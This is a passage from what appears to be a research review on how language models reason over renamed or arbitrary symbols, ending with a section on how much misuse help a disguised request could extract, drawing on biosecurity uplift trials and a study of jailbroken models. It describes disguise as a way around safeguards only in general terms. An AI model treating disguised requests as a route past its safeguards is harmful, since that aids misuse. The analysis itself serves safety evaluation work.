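With one attempt per task, a single domain can also change the result. If Floortile is excluded, Gemini solved 79 tasks in the identified group both before and after renaming. If Transport is excluded instead, where Gemini's score rose by four, its total fell from 74 to 63 after renaming.

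### What written reasoning can show

The reasoning that outsiders can read is often incomplete. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* describes thought summaries as condensed versions of the model's raw reasoning. A summary could easily omit a passing remark that a task looks like an elevator problem, so "never identified" means that no identification appeared in the text the researchers could inspect.

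A model's written reasoning, even when complete, may not show how it reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that the text need not match what happens inside the model. Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the early Mystery Blocksworld tests, says that his laboratory replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text without reducing a model's performance on a formal task. He suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning. If so, a model could draw on familiar solutions without naming the original problem.

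Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research. He argues that one prominent set of failures, reported by researchers at Apple, came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His objection concerns how well models reason, and it doesn't show that their written reasoning is a full record. A model could recognise Sokoban without mentioning it, or mention it without using that recognition to form the plan. Changing the task gives firmer evidence than reading the reasoning alone.

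### Disguises that hide more than names

A more thorough disguise changes how a problem looks while keeping its structure. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, turned tic-tac-toe into a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30:

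| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 11 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 13 |

Claiming 7, 12 and 11 is therefore the same as completing the top row in tic-tac-toe. The models never saw the square, and could either work out the connection to tic-tac-toe or just add the numbers.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how often three small models chose a best move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. For the number game, the last column shows how many summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe by name.

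| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, number game | Summaries naming tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the original game least often and played best. Its improvement over the ordinary game could be due to chance, but its score was nearly perfect, so it probably didn't need to recognise tic-tac-toe. The renamed game is small enough to play by arithmetic. For example, if the opponent holds 7 and 12, the player must take 11.

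The other two models did worse in the number game, either because they missed the connection or because they had difficulty with the sums. Comparing the moves in number-game answers that mention tic-tac-toe with the moves in those that don't would help distinguish between these explanations.

A similar disguise made Gemini 3 Pro less reliable on a larger planning task, but it could still plan. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) rewrote Blocksworld as a set of rules for changing the links in a network, with no mention of towers or stacking. The model began to fail occasionally when the goal had about 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150. In ordinary Blocksworld, it did not begin to fail until the goal had more than 100. In another test, which also increased the number and height of the towers, it solved some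 larger problems in the network version than in the ordinary one, but its errors began earlier.

Losing the familiar picture of blocks may have caused the earlier failures. Bohnet and colleagues note that the network format is also much less common, so the model may have trained on it less. The network format doesn't rule out recognition either, since a capable model might still detect that the network behaves like stacks of blocks.

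The game study by Świechowski and colleagues is weaker evidence that models work with the symbols they are given. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings than with placeholders. Recognition does not readily explain that difference, because both remove the words that would identify a game.

### Clues outside the names

In the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, Li found that none of the five models tried to translate the random names back into arithmetic or mentioned Peano's axioms, the game's basic rules. The reasoning models' accuracy also stayed fairly stable. Together, these findings suggest that the reasoning models could prove at least simple theorems directly from the rules in the prompt.

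The lack of any mention of arithmetic is weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't recognise it, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' raw reasoning, as Quanta Magazine reports. Li also points out that scrambling the names leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could have recognised it without writing this down. A stricter test would use invented axioms that no textbook contains.

Surrounding text can also reveal the original, even when every name in the problem is new. In the single-cell study by Zhang and Li, replacing gene names with codes generally made questions unanswerable without data, but models still answered one question correctly 80% of the time. The background text described the study well enough for models to recall its finding that genes linked to macular degeneration, an eye disease, are active in Müller glia, a type of cell in the retina.

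Files can also contain such clues. While Zhang and Li were developing the test, one agent used a file name left inside a compressed file to detect that the data had been edited. They then rewrote every file in a standard format to remove traces of their edits. To prevent recognition, an experimenter therefore has to check the background, files and answer options as well as the names.

### Recovering the meanings when asked

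A model may be able to work out what strange names mean but not do so while planning. Obadinma and Zhu tested this with the names they had optimised to make plans fail. They told DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini that the names in a task had been corrupted, and asked for a sensible replacement for each one. They then put the replacements into the task and asked for a plan.

In Go To Object, another model rated 82% of o4-mini's replacements as matching the function of the original names, compared with 9% of the optimised names. R1 also recovered most of the meanings in that task and then planned well. In Blocksworld, only about half of each model's replacements matched, even though loose matches counted, such as any common object for a block.

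The table compares planning success under the translated names with the results for other names from the same study.

| Task and model | Original | Optimised | Translated | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100% | 60% | 98% | 94% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 40% | 64% | 44% |
| Blocksworld, R1 | 89% | 33% | 55% | 56% |

Translation restored almost all of the score o4-mini had lost in Go To Object, but less than half of what either model had lost in Blocksworld. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that models can understand a task without being able to plan in its vocabulary, and suggest that models struggle to interpret names and plan at the same time.

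The last column makes this explanation less certain. Translation supplies meanings, but it also removes the harmful optimised names. Random words only remove those names, yet they produced nearly the same score as translation for o4-mini in Go To Object and for R1 in Blocksworld. Only o4-mini in Blocksworld did much better with translated names than with random words. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from removing the optimised names rather than from supplying their meanings.

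Unlike the planning prompt, the translation prompt also helped the models by warning them that something was wrong with the names and by making it a separate task to find the meanings. A prompt that asks only for a plan doesn't tell the model to translate the names first. The model also has to keep reading and writing the strange names, which can mislead it again at each step.

In one failed Blocksworld task, R1 wrote "Perhaps the objects are not what I think" and saw that the first action in its plan was impossible, but submitted the plan anyway. Noticing a problem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will fix it. A useful further test would warn a model about the names without changing them, to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of better names.

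Models can recover meanings from even less information when that is their task. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers gave a model only anonymised records of actions and what followed them. In one environment, where the numbers 1 to 6 stood for blocks, the model inferred that one part of each record described a vertical stack and another the item being held. The researchers judged such answers by reading them, so the result shows that recovery is possible but not precisely how often it succeeds.

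### The cost in time and tokens

Even when renaming barely changes accuracy, it can make a task slower and more expensive. In Li's study, all five models took longer over proofs with scrambled names, and Li suggests this is because they had to search more or reconstruct the context. But the measured time runs from sending a question to receiving the answer, so it also includes writing out awkward names and any delay on the company's servers.

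Token counts are a better measure of effort, and they also rose when Corrêa and colleagues renamed the planning tasks they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rada and Lisý found that models wrote more per move as the disguises of tic-tac-toe became more complex. But extra tokens don't show whether a model solved the renamed problem or recognised the original, because keeping track of new symbols and identifying the original both take effort.

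Harmful names don't always produce more reasoning. In the stress test, R1's average output in Blocksworld was about 2.2 times as long with optimised names as with the original ones. In Go To Object, its output was about a quarter shorter with the optimised names, although R1 failed much more often. A model can fail because it runs out of space or because it stops too soon.

If renaming makes a model reason for longer, a fixed token limit can lower its accuracy even when its reasoning is just as sound. When reasoning becomes k times as long, tasks that used to need between L/k and L tokens will exceed a limit of L. With a limit of 60,000 tokens and reasoning that is 50% longer, this affects tasks that used to need between 40,000 and 60,000 tokens. If the model had solved 15 such tasks on a 100-task test, its score would fall by 15 points.

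In the security puzzles studied by Honarvar and colleagues, each model had up to 200,000 tokens. Across all the changes to the code, not only renaming, running out of tokens caused 97.9% of the failures, while repeated wrong answers caused only 1.1%. The researchers conclude that the changes mostly made models do more work rather than reason incorrectly. However, some of the unfinished attempts might have ended in wrong answers, and finding out how many would require a higher token limit.

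Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its token limit, which may also explain part of its small loss on the renamed planning tasks. Repeating those tasks with a higher limit would show how much. Counting only the finished attempts would not be enough to tell, because the model is most likely to run out of tokens on the hardest tasks.

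## What in the network lets a model reason over arbitrary symbols, and can training strengthen it?

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, but researchers can also study the network itself when its weights are public. In several such models, they have found components that track a word's role in a pattern, almost regardless of which word it is. Other research shows that models confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its conclusion is believable, which would help explain why misleading names can do more harm than meaningless ones. Training can make models better at using arbitrary symbols, but the gains don't always carry over to other tasks.

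### Attention heads and patching

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adjusts those numbers. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. Each head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one, then copies mainly from those with the highest scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An attention head called an induction head finds the first "Aunt" and copies the word after it, so the model predicts "Sally". This copying works only when a word appears twice, so it can't explain how a model applies a pattern to new words.

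Researchers use activation patching to find out what a head contributes. They run the model on two prompts, save the head's output from one, and use it to replace the head's output on the other. If the answer changes as their theory predicts, the head carries the information they were looking for.

### From words to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used patching to study Meta's Llama3-70B. Each prompt had two groups of three words that followed a rule, then the first two words of a third group for the model to complete. Under the rule ABA, the last word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The words were random, so Llama could not infer the answer from associations between them, yet it was right 95% of the time.

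Suppose the prompt is "dax wug dax, blick fep blick, zorp tiv". The next word should be "zorp", and Yang and colleagues think the network finds it in three stages.

In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each group. They match the second "dax" to the first word of its group and pass on the position of the match, but little about the word itself. The last words of both examples then have the same label, A, although one is "dax" and the other is "blick".

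In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads apply the pattern to these labels. At the end of the prompt, they use the last word of each example to predict that another A comes next.

In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the label back into a word by finding the word with the role A in the unfinished group, "zorp", and copying it to the output.

To test the first two stages, the researchers paired prompts that have different rules but the same answer.

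| Rule | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dax wug dax | blick fep blick | zorp tiv | zorp |
| ABB | wug dax dax | fep blick blick | tiv zorp | zorp |

They copied the output of the abstraction heads at the last word of each example from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. Those words are "dax" and "blick" in both prompts, and only their roles differ. The answer should therefore stay the same if the output encodes the words, but if it encodes the roles, the model should follow ABB and favour "tiv", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The patch did push the model towards "tiv", as did patching the symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt.

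To measure the effect, let d be the model's score for "tiv" minus its score for "zorp". The causal effect is

s = d(after patching) − d(before patching)

If "zorp" leads by 4 before the patch and by 1 after it, s is 3, but the model would still answer "zorp". So a head with a positive s influences the answer but may not determine it.

Disabling heads gave further evidence. As the researchers disabled more of the heads with the strongest effects at any one stage, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they chose the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

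An extended version of the study covers 13 models and adds two kinds of analogy. Yang and colleagues found the three stages in the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families, but the evidence was unclear for the older GPT-2, which also did poorly at the task. All 13 models have public weights, so the study doesn't cover leading commercial models. Repeating one of two words is far simpler than planning with renamed actions, which requires a model to keep many labels apart over many steps. The researchers patched only prompts that Llama had answered correctly, so they learned more about why it succeeds than why it fails.

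The labels aren't perfectly abstract, either. The outputs of the first two stages still contained traces of the particular words, and Yang and colleagues suggest these traces might contribute to content effects.

A model can also have this mechanism without fully using it. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that the three stages were detectable in three model families well before the models became accurate. When the prompt had only one example, patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. In a companion paper, Wessel reports that patches from the middle stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common, which is strong evidence that this stage doesn't depend on particular words.

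### Why varied training data matters

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task to see when the mechanism appears. They tested for it by changing a word's role without changing the word. At the last word of the example, they subtracted the network's average activation for A and added its average for B, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. A high rate means a role label, independent of the particular word, controls the answer.

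The table compares less varied training data with more varied data.

| What differed in training | Less varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Words that always had the same role | All | about 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | nearly 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

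We can learn little about the mechanism from the first row, because networks trained on 200 prompts could not solve new ones at all. The second row is more informative. Every word was always an A or always a B in training, and the networks still solved new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but they could have done so by learning each word's usual role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a much larger vocabulary succeeded.

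Longer training could make up for a small vocabulary. Networks with a vocabulary of only 50 or 100 words first solved the task without role labels, then developed the labels when training continued long after the networks had become accurate.

The network's design mattered much less than the data. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the standard design.

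These networks reproduced only the first of the three stages. Li and Webb suspect that the other two require a wider variety of rules, but they haven't tested this. We also don't know how closely this experiment resembles the training of large models, which uses all kinds of text. If the same principle holds for large models, they should treat "x" as a mere label more easily than they do "unload", because "x" can stand for almost anything while "unload" nearly always means taking something out.

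### Validity and believability in the same direction

Large models also have internal representations in which meaning interferes with logic. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They separately asked the models whether the conclusions were true.

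For each question, they calculated a direction in the network's activations:

v(validity) = average when the model answers "valid" − average when it answers "invalid"

v(plausibility) = average when it answers "true" − average when it answers "false"

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the similarity between validity and plausibility was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. As a check, they compared validity with two unrelated concepts, including whether a request is harmless. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap isn't simply a result of asking questions with two possible answers.

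The overlap affects what models answer. Steering a model by adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in certain late layers often reversed its judgement of whether an argument was valid. Steering with the validity direction likewise reversed judgements of whether a statement was true. Models with more closely aligned directions also tended to show a larger content effect, the average gain in accuracy when belief and logic agree. The content effect was about 5.6 percentage points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the directions.

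Steering can also reduce the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one layer.

| Model | Content effect, answer only | With steering | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 points | 4 points | 1 point |

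The researchers highlight the layer where steering worked best, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. Qwen3-14B's published accuracy is 96.7% both with steering and with written reasoning, which could be a copying error.

Written reasoning reduced the content effect without significantly changing how closely the two directions aligned, so it seems to help models work around the overlap rather than remove it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. This would resemble Li and Webb's result, where networks did not need to learn roles when each word always had the same one. But neither study tested this explanation in a large model.

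### Two influences on one answer

The two studies found different mechanisms, both in Qwen2.5 models, which suggests that one network can contain both. Because layers add their outputs together, a task's structure and meaning can both affect the same answer.

| Names | From structure | From meaning | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Neutral | +2 | 0 | +2 |
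| Misleading | +2 | −3 | −1 |

The model answers correctly when names are helpful or neutral and incorrectly when they are misleading, even though its ability to use the structure stays the same. This would fit the programming study by Thimmaiah and colleagues, where swapping operators usually did more harm than using unfamiliar symbols. Real networks are more complicated because later layers also transform what earlier ones add. No study described here measured both influences on the same task.

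The example also leaves out the difficulty of keeping many neutral labels apart, which would reduce the contribution from structure.

### A theory of unseen symbols

The importance of varied data also has a mathematical basis. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, analysed tasks built from templates such as "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", where α and β stand for any two variable names. The network trains on some names and must then give the right output for names it has never seen.

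They proved that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn any task of this kind if each input fits only one template. With high probability, its error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, δ sets how small the chance of a larger error is, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is high when no single name appears too often. If each example uses two of 1,000 equally common names, any given name appears in one example out of 500, so ρ is 500. With 4,000 names, ρ is 2,000 and the second term halves. More examples with the same names reduce only the first term.

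A transformer can reason over arbitrary symbols because it compares the symbols within an input. AA and BB share no symbols, but each contains a repetition, which BC doesn't. A plain network without attention compares inputs only by the symbols they share, so it treats BB and BC as equally different from AA. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that such networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they have. Li and Webb succeeded with a plain network, but its test words came from the same vocabulary as its training words, so their result is consistent with the proof.

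The proof covers a single, extremely wide layer and trains only the last step of the network, so it doesn't predict how much data a real model needs. It is also limited to tasks where the answer is a number. The researchers proved that when the answer is itself a new symbol, large transformers can fail even to copy it. This failure matters less for the random strings in renaming tests, which usually split into tokens the model saw in training.

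Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which strengthens comparisons between identical symbols, cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. Adding a second number per head made copying possible. With both changes, GPT-2 became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

### Training on arbitrary labels

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues at Google (2023) trained existing language models to rely less on familiar words. They took 22 sets of classification problems, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, removed the instructions, and replaced labels like "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones like "foo" and "bar". A model then has to work out what "foo" means from the solved examples in the prompt.

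The table shows the average accuracy of three sizes of Flan-PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on eleven other classification tasks before and after this training. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size | Familiar labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
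| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

All three models became better at using arbitrary labels, but the smallest did worse with familiar ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a small model this way can override what it already knows.

The improvement carried over to a kind of problem that the training had not included. In one test, models had to work out a rule, such as removing the last number in a list, from examples. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest.

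Symbol tuning was less successful at overcoming misleading labels. When the examples labeled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", the training raised accuracy by 26 to 34 points, but on average the models still did no better than guessing. Learning to use meaningless labels evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can ignore the usual meaning of familiar ones.

### Rewarding an abstract solution

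A more recent method trains models to restate a problem before solving it. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, applied it to school mathematics. Take a problem in which Oliver picks 20 kiwis on Friday and 28 on Saturday, then shares them among six friends. A language model first replaces the numbers with in0, in1 and in2. The model in training then breaks the problem into smaller questions and writes the solution in symbols:

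out0 = in0 + in1

out1 = out0 / in2

An equation solver puts the numbers back and gets 8. The same two lines solve the problem for any fruit, names or numbers.

The model first learns from worked solutions in this format, then through reinforcement learning. It earns one reward if its equations lead to the right answer, and another for how closely they match the reference solution:

reward = r_max × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer solution)

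Suppose the reference is "out0 = in0 + in1", which has five symbols, and the model writes a minus instead of the plus. The answer is wrong, but changing one of its five symbols would correct it, so the model still earns 80% of this reward.

The table compares AbstRaL with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with plain reinforcement learning on standard solutions. The first two columns of scores use the 100 original questions from *GSM-Symbolic* and their versions with new names and numbers. The last column comes from a separate benchmark that adds useless details.

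| Model and method | Original questions | New names and numbers | Useless details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompting | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, plain reinforcement learning | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 44% | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompting | 95% | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 91% | 90% | 82% |

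AbstRaL clearly helped the smaller model. The larger model gained only two or three points on the changed questions and lost four on the originals, so its drop from original to changed questions became much smaller partly because it did worse on the originals.

The equation solver and other outside tools explain little of the improvement, because both models did almost as well when they performed every step themselves. Reinforcement learning mattered more, since without it the larger model's score on problems with new names and numbers fell from 90% to 79%. The larger model's resistance to irrelevant details came largely from the solution format, in which the model lists the smaller questions and picks out the relevant facts for each. With a simpler format, its score on problems containing irrelevant details fell from 82% to 67%.

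Gao and colleagues also tested whether AbstRaL training helped with other tasks. The larger model's accuracy rose from 44% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, but by less than half a point on the MATH benchmark and on most subjects in a test of general knowledge. On the AIME competition, it rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. They didn't test planning or proofs with renamed symbols, so we don't know whether AbstRaL would help there.

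### Reinforcement learning and newer models

Reasoning models may handle new names better partly because many of them are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In Mystery Blocksworld, for instance, o1-mini did far better than Llama 3.1 405B, although the two had similar scores with the ordinary names. Rewarding correct answers could discourage a model from relying on what words usually mean, if the training problems are varied enough that doing so causes mistakes. This is an inference from Li and Webb's work on small networks, and they did not test it in reasoning models.

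Other results suggest that the reward alone is not enough. In the AbstRaL study, the larger model's performance dropped about as much on new names and numbers after plain reinforcement learning on school problems as it had before. Reasoning models also differ. When random strings replaced the names in planning tasks, DeepSeek-R1's performance fell much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Longer written reasoning could also explain much of the improvement. In the syllogism study, it reduced the content effect but did not separate validity from plausibility inside the network. Reasoning models may therefore handle new names better because they write out more steps, even if their internal representations are no more abstract.

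Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of one model on the same checkable problems, one with the original names and the other with new random names each time. Both copies would then take renamed tests of an unfamiliar kind, with the same limit on written reasoning. If the second copy retained more of its score, varied names would be part of the explanation. If both copies improved equally over the model before this training, the cause would more likely be the reinforcement learning itself or the way it changes their written reasoning.

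## How much help could a disguised request for misuse obtain?

A disguised request would usually get less help from a model than an open one, but with the strongest models the difference may be small. How much that help would matter is harder to estimate, because test scores do not measure what a person can accomplish with a model. Trials with human participants do measure this, but the main ones so far did not test disguised requests. Any estimate has to combine those trials with the evidence on how well models perform on altered tasks.

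### The baseline for uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives its user, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The ratio doesn't show the size of the gain, since a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15% and one from 30% to 90% both give 3. It is also infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. They recommend testing people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether people add anything to its output or simply pass it on.

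Some organisations count any improvement in human performance as uplift, while others count only improvement on harmful tasks, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measure help with creating a plan separately from help with improving an existing one, and decide in advance what counts as a material gain. Someone who already has a plan may need much less help from a model.

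When people disguise their requests to a model, the share of their score they keep can differ greatly from the share they keep of their uplift, which is their gain over using other tools. Suppose they complete 10% of tasks with other tools and 50% when they ask the model openly. If disguising their requests lowers this to 40%, they keep 80% of their score and 75% of their uplift, because the gain shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30. If open requests instead get them only to 12%, and disguised ones leave them at 10%, they keep 83% of their score but none of their uplift.

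As freely available models improve, they also raise the baseline of "other available means", so a disguised request to a stronger model adds less.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on computers. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve research or cause harm. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the models included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

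Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so accuracy clearly improved, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

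Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, by 28% to 22% on one of them. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become experts.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one set, the models scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices evidently failed to get everything the models could offer, or rejected correct answers.

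One of the eight sets showed no uplift: people scored 53% with models and 58% without. Everyone who attempted it had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the advantage of having a model. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it still illustrates how much uplift depends on what people have without the model.

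The study has other limits. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found test questions online, and the results on the written questions came from only ten people. The study also doesn't measure how much disguising a request hinders the user, because nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards and so had little reason to disguise anything. Those models date from 2025, and newer safeguards may interfere more often.

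### Novices in a laboratory

Practical work also takes tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice rather than reading. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of whether a model could supply it. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1.

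| Outcome | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With groups this small, even the first row is weak evidence. If o1 made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four people who succeeded in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden part of any difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the procedure was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people could do it without a model.

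An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants said its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

A much larger trial found no clear uplift in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete five tasks relevant to biosecurity. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). However, people with models did better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of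 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the researchers' calculation, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Some of the failures came from bad advice rather than poor lab technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the trial's conversations and notebooks for a stage where participants had to make choices they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work. Twelve people went on to succeed, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the hands-on part was less of a barrier than it had seemed.

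Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models did much worse on poorly written questions. A new trial could so find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience as a security measure.

Neither laboratory study tested disguised requests. The procedure at Los Alamos was harmless, so participants had no reason to disguise their requests. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

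### The argument that disguise limits uplift

Removing names can prevent a model from providing the knowledge a user wants, as it did when codes replaced gene names and AI agents had no data to analyse. The user can avoid this problem by including every necessary fact in the request, but must already know those facts. Disguising a request therefore shifts some of the work from the model to the user, including the part a novice is least able to do.

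A disguise also adds errors, because unfamiliar labels are easy to confuse, especially over many steps. The user then has to apply the answer to the real situation. If only the labels have changed, restoring them takes no expertise. An abstract answer is harder to use because it leaves out whatever the question left out. For example, the earlier delivery task could be restated as an item, a carrier and a network of points. The answer may be to move the carrier to the neighbouring point, but the real truck may be too tall for a bridge on that road. Someone has to notice that its height matters, although neither the question nor the answer mentions it.

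Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models averaged only about 45% on answers they were completely sure of. Novices without models judged their own answers even less well, averaging about 35% when completely sure.

### Replies to the argument

Stronger models often lose less performance, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the planning tests with random names. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured how much models' test scores fall when users get around their safeguards. The average relative loss was 33.1% in the weakest model tested and 7.7% in the strongest, and losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on recall. The loss in uplift could be larger or smaller than the loss in test scores.

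Self-contained problems, such as calculations and formal proofs, don't depend on names, and strong models do well on many of them whatever the labels. The point about lost knowledge is therefore weaker for the parts of a project that can stand alone. Someone still has to know which parts those are, how to combine the answers, and how to do the practical work.

Experts can also do the translating. They can tell which details matter and are more likely to spot a bad answer, so the evidence about novices doesn't apply to them. We don't know whether experts would gain more or less than novices. They can do more without a model, which leaves less room for uplift, but they can also make better use of its answers. A researcher from the trial of 153 novices, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), argues that work on trials of expert uplift should start now because they will be much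 harder to run.

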